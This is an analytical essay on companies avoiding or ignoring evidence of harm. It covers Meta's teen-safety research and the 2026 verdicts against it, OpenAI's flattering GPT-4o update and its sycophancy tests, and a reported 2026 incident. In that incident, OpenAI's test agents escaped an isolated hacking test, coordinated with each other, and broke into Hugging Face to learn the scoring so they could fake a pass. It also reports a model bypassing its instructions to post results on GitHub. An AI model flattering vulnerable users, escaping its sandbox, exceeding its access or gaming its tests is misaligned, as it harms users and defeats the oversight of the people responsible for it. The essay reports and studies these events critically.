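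Meta then ended the project, according to a court filing by school districts suing the company. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the filing, which became public in November 2025, also says Meta internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. An employee objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". TechSpot reports that others compared keeping quiet about the result to the tobacco industry's conduct. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

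Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said instead that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The American Bazaar. He has also argued that the result showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit.

This is a real weakness. Unlike patients on a placebo, who don't know that they are missing the drug, people who give up Facebook know that they have done so. Those who have read that it causes unhappiness may expect to feel better and report that they do. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about expectations beforehand, or by measuring something less subjective, such as sleep. But the researchers could have foreseen the problem when they designed the study, and as far as the public evidence shows, Meta objected after seeing the result.

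The most revealing evidence would be a document showing what Meta planned to do with a favorable result. If managers would have published the study had it shown a benefit, its method was not their real reason for stopping it. A company that checks only unwelcome findings for flaws will end up with misleadingly positive research, even if every flaw it finds is real.

Another experiment from the same year counts against the plaintiffs' account. Before the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics who paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports the results for about 35,000 participants, including a comparison group that deactivated for only the first week. Those who stayed off Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression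 and anxiety, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

So Meta did not refuse all experiments that might show harm, but the election study was about adults and mainly about politics, so it was no substitute for research on teenagers. Meta, like GSK with rosiglitazone, had paid for the first unwelcome result, so Mercury is not the simplest kind of strategic ignorance. Meta is still accused of avoiding a firmer result.

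### Virtual reality and children

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former Meta researchers who had studied users of the company's virtual-reality headsets, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 9, 2025. They said that after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers screened research on children's safety and sometimes changed or blocked it. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. He said his superiors ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes.

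Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they relied on a few selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. This number does not disprove the allegations, because lawyers can approve a study after removing its most awkward questions. The original proposals and the lawyers' edits would be better evidence.

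Meta also had a legal reason to delete some data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies that knowingly collect personal data from children under 13 to get a parent's consent. A recording of a family discussing a nine-year-old could break this rule and would also be evidence that Meta knew young children were using its headsets. Deleting it might protect the child's privacy, the company or both.

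If the testimony is accurate, this is a clearer example of strategic ignorance than Mercury, because lawyers intervened before researchers could ask their questions. The 2026 trials were about Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, so their verdicts do not show whether the testimony is accurate.

### Why ignorance can pay

The sociologist Linsey McGoey did much to develop the idea of strategic ignorance. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), she studied Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers competed over who could claim to have known least. She argues that ignorance can be an asset because it helps organizations deny liability after a crisis. In *The Unknowers* (2019), she uses the term broadly, so that it also covers exploiting existing uncertainty. Such a broad concept is hard to disprove because managers who skillfully avoid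 knowledge leave no record of doing so.

Meta's legal defense shows how a company can benefit from uncertainty. In a case brought by 29 states, Meta argued that its executives could not have knowingly misled the public about addiction because the science was unsettled, and that the beliefs of some employees should not count as the knowledge of the executives who spoke. These are ordinary legal arguments, and scientists do disagree about social media. But a company with better data than anyone else can help keep a question unsettled by not investigating it.

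The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described manufacturers' financial incentive not to test their products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a slow-acting chemical usually have to prove that it caused their illness, which they can't do without research. Often only the manufacturer can do that research early, but testing costs it money and may give plaintiffs evidence against it. Wagner proposed reversing the burden of proof for companies that had not done basic safety tests.

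A hypothetical example shows the incentive. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new feature of its app harms teenagers. A harmful feature would cause €100 million of damage. A reliable test costs €1 million, and redesigning a harmful feature costs €30 million. If the company never tests, it expects to pay for only 10% of the damage, because victims will struggle to prove their case. If it tests, finds harm and launches anyway, it expects to pay for 60%, because its own report will help the victims.

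Without a test, the company's expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × €100 million = €2 million. If it tests and finds the feature harmful, it will redesign it, since the redesign costs €30 million and the company would otherwise expect to pay €60 million in damages. Its expected cost with a test is therefore €1 million + 0.2 × €30 million = €7 million. Not testing saves the company €5 million on average, but exposes users to expected damage of €20 million.

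Under Wagner's rule, a court would treat untested harm much like known harm. If the company then had to pay for 60% of the damage whether or not it had tested, skipping the test would cost it €12 million.

| Legal rule | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove harm, even if the company did no research | €2 million | €7 million |
| Untested harm counts like known harm | €12 million | €7 million |
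| The company pays for all harm | €20 million | €7 million |

A legal duty to test, enforced with fines, could have the same effect. The fine must be more than the €5 million the company saves by not testing, and more than €10 million if regulators catch half of the companies that skip the test.

But a duty to test does not always prevent harm. If the redesign cost €70 million, the company would run the test, find the harm and launch the feature anyway, because it would expect to pay only €60 million in damages. Preventing that requires a release criterion as well, or liability for the full €100 million.

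*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, shows that firms may test less if they must publish their results than if they can keep bad ones to themselves. Suppose that publishing a finding of harm would drive away users worth €40 million to the company in the example. Testing would then cost the company €15 million on average, so even Wagner's rule would no longer make testing worthwhile. A duty to publish therefore works best together with a duty to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the problem also disappears if firms must pay for all the harm they cause.

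The example leaves out two reasons to test. Courts can hold a company negligent for failing to discover what it should have known, so ignorance offers only partial protection. Research can also help the business. A 2023 presentation at Instagram reported that teenagers who said the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it.

### What the trials established

In California, a young woman sued Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, over depression and anxiety that she blamed on compulsive use of their apps as a child. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of dangers. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on every question, according to Good Morning America (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) put the total award at $6 million, half of it punitive,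 with Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

A day before the California verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about the dangers to children. The jury counted 75,000 violations, based on how many minors had used the platforms without being properly informed, and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

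After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million toward repairing the damage. The two sums together equal about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue, at the rate PPC Land (2026) reports for the second quarter of 2026. Meta said it would appeal.

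Judge Biedscheid accepted an estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem because of social media. The estimate came from a survey, adjusted for other possible causes. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm, but the judge found their approach too restrictive. Surveys like this cannot rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online. A long randomized experiment with teenagers would have been stronger evidence, but it would have raised ethical problems.

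In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the main claims in the states' federal case to continue. At that stage, a judge has to interpret disputed evidence in favor of the side opposing the motion, so her order establishes only that a jury could reasonably believe the states. According to the order, Zuckerberg answered "Yes" when asked under oath whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

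| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People felt better after a week without Facebook | Internal documents quoted by plaintiffs | Meta disputes the study's method |
| Meta ended Mercury because of its result | Plaintiffs' allegation | Meta denies it |
| Lawyers restricted virtual-reality research on children | Testimony by two former researchers | Meta denies it |
| Meta was negligent and failed to warn users | California jury | Verdict under appeal |
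| Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law | New Mexico jury | Meta said it would appeal |
| Meta's platforms contributed to a public nuisance | New Mexico judge | Meta said it would appeal |

The verdicts support the view that Meta knew of serious risks and did too little about them, but they don't establish that it avoided learning more. Meta had measured most of the dangers in the New Mexico findings but had no rule about what to do with the results.

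### The case against punishing research

Some studies should be stopped. A flawed experiment can lead a company to remove a harmless feature or keep a dangerous one, and it uses money that could pay for a better study. Research on children also requires parental consent and careful handling of private information. A company can make its decision to stop a study credible by writing down its criteria for stopping before the results arrive, applying them whether the results are favorable or not, and commissioning a better study of the same question.

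Publicity can also discourage research. Meta's internal studies made headlines in 2021 and were used as evidence in court five years later. A company that had never asked teenagers about body image would have had no such slides to leak. Other platforms may be just as harmful. Biedscheid noted that Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals typically threaten to publish a child's nude images, and that more American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram. If Sattizahn and Savage are right, Meta responded to the 2021 disclosures by giving its lawyers more control over research.

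This is a good argument for requiring the same tests of every large platform, so that no company stands out merely for having run them, but a weaker one for letting companies keep their findings secret. Parents can't take account of a danger they haven't heard of, and much of the anger at Meta came from the contrast between its internal research and its public assurances. Publishing the Instagram studies in 2020, with their limitations, would have brought bad press but made it harder to accuse the company of a cover-up.

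### New safeguards, but no launch test

Meta changed its products after Haugen's disclosures. In September 2021, it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. It later introduced reminders to take a break, and in September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact young users and what they can see. According to the federal order, an internal document suggested that features such as Take a Break served as "proof points" but "weren't effective at reducing behaviors". Gonzalez Rogers cited this as support for the states' theory that the tools were a public relations stunt, but a jury would still have to decide whether that was true.

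The New Mexico judgment goes further but applies only to users in that state. Meta must limit people under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes by default. It must also report how much child sexual abuse material it detects and improve its detection rate by at least 5% within five years. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), Meta has no deadline for introducing the new safety features.

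Biedscheid declined to order changes to the recommendation algorithms. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would probably violate free speech protections and the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' content. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators because the whole industry uses them. He also rejected an outside safety monitor, who would have decided which harms to measure and how much of each was acceptable. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year.

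These measures restrict products already in use, and none makes the launch of a new feature depend on how it affects teenagers. Meta is already subject to a broadly similar rule for privacy. Since 2020, a Federal Trade Commission order has required it to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

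## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI put each new version of ChatGPT through several kinds of tests before release, but none measured whether the chatbot flattered people. Meta similarly had no launch test for effects on teenagers' mental health.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon shared examples of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly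 and powerfully."

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company published a short postmortem within days and a much fuller one on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article that November drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

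### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

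The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with memory changes and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The established signals score the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to user ratings would pass if tested separately, but together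 they would lead the model to favor the flattering answer.

Outsiders first suspected the system prompt, because a leaked copy included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Willison later reported that OpenAI had ruled out this phrase as the cause. OpenAI used a new prompt warning against "sycophantic flattery" as a temporary fix until it restored the older model.

### Four kinds of check

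OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the update. The company picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested them on a small share of users. The winner, known internally as HH, went through all four kinds of check that OpenAI used at the time.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for HH | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Helped to choose among candidates |
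| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | "Slightly off" | Advisory |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to reach the final round | Some could block the launch |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group of users | Favorable | Decisive in practice |

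OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and hired outsiders to attack the models. A person who stops taking medication and wants encouragement has no malicious intent, so the tests that could block a launch largely did not cover the harm of encouraging them.

OpenAI had people spot-check the model's personality before launch, but their judgment did not count the way a failed safety test would have. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), an academic commentary, attributes the mistake partly to the spot checks' lower status.

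### What the testers noticed

OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under that standard, a model should act as "a firm sounding board" for a user's ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

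In its longer postmortem, OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It said testers had not explicitly flagged it in HH, because some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's somewhat different account, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

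Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI needed a better way to describe and measure what they noticed, but if they had already identified the problem, it needed a rule that gave their objection some weight. Dated messages from the channel would show which was the case.

Some staff had worried about vulnerable users for years. In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief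 executive, received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and he asked colleagues to investigate.

These warnings were mostly about emotional dependence and strange conversations, so they don't prove that anyone predicted the April fault. But they weaken OpenAI's explanation that deeply personal use had not been "a primary focus" because it was less common a year earlier.

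Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few expert testers disliked it. They released it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had relevant experience and a concern they could not quantify, while those in favor of going ahead had figures.

The managers had some reason for their choice, however. Experienced testers may find something slightly wrong with every new version, and OpenAI has not published how often such feelings were justified. If testers had felt uneasy about all five major updates since GPT-4o's launch, a rule that any unease blocks a release would have stopped all of them. It would have been more practical to delay HH for a few days and test the complaint, for instance by giving both versions the same mediocre business plans and counting how often each called them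 brilliant.

### Why user approval missed the fault

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

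Those results were probably accurate. People liked HH, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of it. But flattery tends to raise all three measures, so the fault looked like an improvement in the test. OpenAI had also used the thumbs data in training, which made them a poor independent check on its effects.

Researchers had already described this problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched their views. In a noticeable share of cases, both people and the preference models that developers train to imitate human ratings chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

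An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose 70% of ratings are positive under the old version. Under the new one, the figure rises to 74% for 98% of users and falls to 40% for the remaining 2%, whom the flattery harms. The overall figure still rises, to 73.3%. The real figures might be even more misleading, because a user harmed by flattery, such as a man whom the chatbot has told he is a prophet, may well press the thumbs-up button.

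Many users complained as soon as the update reached everyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that it was a "New Coke phenomenon". In 1985, Coca-Cola introduced a sweeter recipe that had won taste tests, and the public rejected it. Flattering answers may similarly win single comparisons but irritate users after a week. In its short first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

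The complaints came mainly from OpenAI's most vocal users, who could compare examples on social media. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so they may think a compliment about their business idea is deserved until they learn that the model praises everyone else's idea too.

### Tests that already existed

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used AI models to write large numbers of test questions, including a test for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which still uses the sycophancy questions, explains the format. A fictional user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is the percentage of answers that match the user's opinion. If the fictional users are evenly divided between the two positions, a model that ignores their opinions will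 match about half the time. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer.

Another type of test uses factual questions. The model answers, the user objects, and the researchers count how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They have to count these cases separately from those in which the objection leads the model to correct a mistake.

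In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants on four free-form writing tasks and found sycophancy in all five. Georgetown Law links to public test sets from both research projects. OpenAI could have downloaded them before the April update.

Running these tests would have cost very little. If computing costs $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions of about 200 tokens each costs about $2. If the model writes 500-token answers and a second model grades them, the cost is perhaps $15. With 1,000 questions, the test would reliably detect a difference of about four or five percentage points between two versions of the model.

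It is less clear whether such a test would have caught HH. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, argued that OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but also asked what the tests would have shown. A model can praise a terrible business plan without adopting the user's politics, and multiple-choice questions don't give it a chance to gush. The pushback test might have missed the problem too. A good score on an old test could even have strengthened the case for launching.

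*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several tests, developed since the update, that come closer to measuring the April fault. ELEPHANT measures a model's excessive support for the image users want to have of themselves, and researchers can compare the model's score with that of answers written by people. SYCON Bench tracks how quickly a model gives way under repeated pressure. SycoDrift records whether each of the user's claims is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that a model does not lose points for agreeing with something true.

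The lack of a valid measure therefore explains only part of the gap. OpenAI would have needed to adapt the existing tests, but it published a sycophancy score a little over three months after the rollback. There is no sign that anyone stopped a test for fear of the result. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff were already working on a sycophancy test when HH came out, and the company then sped up this work. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. The cuts are consistent with schedule pressure as an explanation, but no public evidence links them to the missing test.

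### After the rollback

The version OpenAI restored, a late March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

A rule that each update must be no more flattering than the last would therefore have protected users poorly, because it would have allowed any update as flattering as GG. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases stretched over months, so an update that lasted a few days cannot explain most of them. HH drew public attention because its flattery was obvious, while less conspicuously flattering versions stayed in use for much longer.

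OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior. It also promised to improve its offline tests, give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with GPT-5 in August, included a sycophancy score, where lower is better. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and its slower "thinking" version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

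OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. Training a model against a known fault is sensible, but it makes a good score less informative. The model may have learned to be frank, or only to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader catches. Adler had warned Goldman in the spring that a developer might teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, says subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term but more dangerous in the long run.

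In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist raised a similar objection about Anthropic, arguing that if the company tests many snapshots of a model during training and adjusts the training until most tests pass, the final model is bound to pass them. The results are then weak evidence about behavior the tests don't cover. For GPT-5, the fall in sycophancy in conversations with real users is better evidence, because those conversations were not a fixed test set. But if a similar automatic grader judged both the tests and the conversations, it could have missed the same problems in each.

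One solution is to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Half of the prompts in one set of tests came from an automated attacker that had not supplied any training data. A company could do the same for flattery by having a separate team write new test conversations that the training staff never see.

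OpenAI did not include a sycophancy score in its safety reports for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 or GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. It may still have measured sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't track the score from one version to the next. GPT-4o remained available until February 13, 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn.

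### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance grew out of research that began before the April update. In the fall of 2024, the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use it more.

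In October 2025, OpenAI introduced two tests based on difficult conversations. The emotional reliance test checks whether the model encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of a person's relationships. The mental health test checks how the model responds to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An automatic grader decides whether each response complies with OpenAI's policies.

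According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update on October 3 raised the share of acceptable responses from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health. The lower figures are for the model OpenAI released in August, before these tests existed. OpenAI deliberately picked cases its models handled badly, so the lower figures do not mean that the August model failed in most ordinary conversations about mental health. They do show how much a company can miss on a risk it has not yet tested for.

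OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company added both tests to its standard set for future releases. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The automatic test showed a drop in undesirable answers of about 95% compared with the August model. The two figures are not directly comparable because they have different baselines and use different conversations, but the clinicians' more modest result is a reason not to take a score of 97.6% at face value. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

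Measuring these problems in real conversations is difficult because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users (about 560,000 people) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages. In a million messages, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged messages would be real cases.

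### Lower scores did not stop releases

OpenAI has since released several models that did worse on these tests than their predecessors. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published on November 12, 2025, reported that both new models did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI released them and promised to investigate further.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, came out a few weeks later. No public evidence shows that the memo affected how the company treated the test result.

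OpenAI made the tests more realistic in March 2026. Until then, the model had responded to the end of a prewritten conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes new tests in which an AI model plays a difficult user and reacts to each answer, and every answer counts toward the score. These tests can reveal a model that starts well but gives in after an hour. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance but worse on self-harm.

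A larger drop followed in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these percentages of replies that complied with its policies:

| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
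| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of replies about self-harm that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant, but it had not seen more undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

As in April 2025, OpenAI gave results from real users more weight than a warning from another test. This time it was looking for harmful responses as well as signs that people liked the model, which is a clear improvement. The remaining weakness is the small number of relevant cases. If each version goes to 100,000 users and 0.15% of them show signs of emotional attachment, each group has 150 such users. Suppose 30 of them get a bad reply from the old version. The new version would need to give bad replies to about 15 more before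 the difference stood out clearly from chance. An increase of a third, from 30 to 40, would usually go unnoticed. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.1 report that such measurements have "wide error bars".

The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests in September 2026. The company also introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" that year, but it uses these to decide when its own staff may use a powerful model, and it developed them in response to a security incident.

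None of these reports gives a minimum score for sycophancy, emotional reliance or mental health below which OpenAI would not release a model. The company may still have blocked launches because of such results, as it promised, but outsiders would not see those cases because a model that never launched would not have a public safety report.

There are good reasons not to set a permanent passing score. OpenAI keeps making the tests harder, and it warns readers not to compare scores from different reports. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on simulated conversations about self-harm in the March report and 81.6% in the August one. With a passing score of 90%, it would have passed in March and failed in August, even if its behavior had not changed. A company with a fixed passing score would also be tempted to keep the test easy.

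But a limit can be revised and can allow exceptions. A drug that exceeds the QT limit usually needs more monitoring but is not automatically rejected. OpenAI could similarly commit to delaying any model with a significant drop in one of these scores until a named person approves a written explanation. Its August report already contained most of that explanation, but readers could not tell how large a drop would have been unacceptable.

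### What an overall score can hide

Even a firm limit would offer little protection if it applied only to an average. In Anthropic's 2026 study of conversations about personal guidance, the sycophancy rate was 9% overall but 38% for spirituality. According to the criteria Willison quotes, Anthropic's classifier looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

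Suppose a company blocks any model that is sycophantic in more than 10% of conversations, and 3% of conversations are about spirituality. If a new version raises the sycophancy rate in those conversations from 38% to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises from 9% to about 9.7%, and the model passes. Some of GPT-4o's most alarming replies in April 2025 were about spirituality. One user reported that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o began insisting that he was "a divine messenger from God".

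Spirituality is also hard to test because there is often no correct answer to compare with the model's reply. A chatbot can respect someone's faith without confirming that God has chosen that person for a mission, but reasonable graders will disagree about which replies go too far. The older tests largely avoided this problem by asking about facts or offering two fixed opinions.

Separate limits for each subject would help but would require more data. With 400 graded conversations about spirituality, the margin of error around a rate of 38% is about five percentage points. Measuring ten subjects this precisely would take 4,000 conversations for each version of the model.

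## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI introduced tests that check models before the public uses them. In July 2026, its models caused harm while the company was still testing them. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, were taking a test of their hacking skills in an isolated environment. They got out and entered part of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

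Some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways eight weeks before the company understood the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that weaknesses in how the company handled early signs contributed to it. A longer technical report, published the same day, gives the dates when staff noticed something and describes what they did next.

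### A test with risks of its own

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards during the test because a model that refuses to hack would look less dangerous than it is.

The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. According to OpenAI, the version of the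 test it was running didn't include the scoring rule they were trying to get around, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

ExploitGym measures whether a model can hack, not whether it will hack someone without permission. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had a threshold for hacking ability. After the incident, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might have crossed a level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. But a very capable model can still stay within its task. OpenAI built a test of how often its models break into other systems during ExploitGym only after they had done so.

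A conventional release criterion would not have helped much either, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. For such a model, the important decision is whether and under what conditions to start the test.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the general danger before the summer. In May, according to Fortune (2026), the company disclosed that another internal model had got around its restrictions and posted test results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, instead of the internal Slack channel specified in its instructions. OpenAI's technical report lists the more specific warnings.

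| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
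| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator rights over a shared software service | They opened a security incident and repaired the service |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
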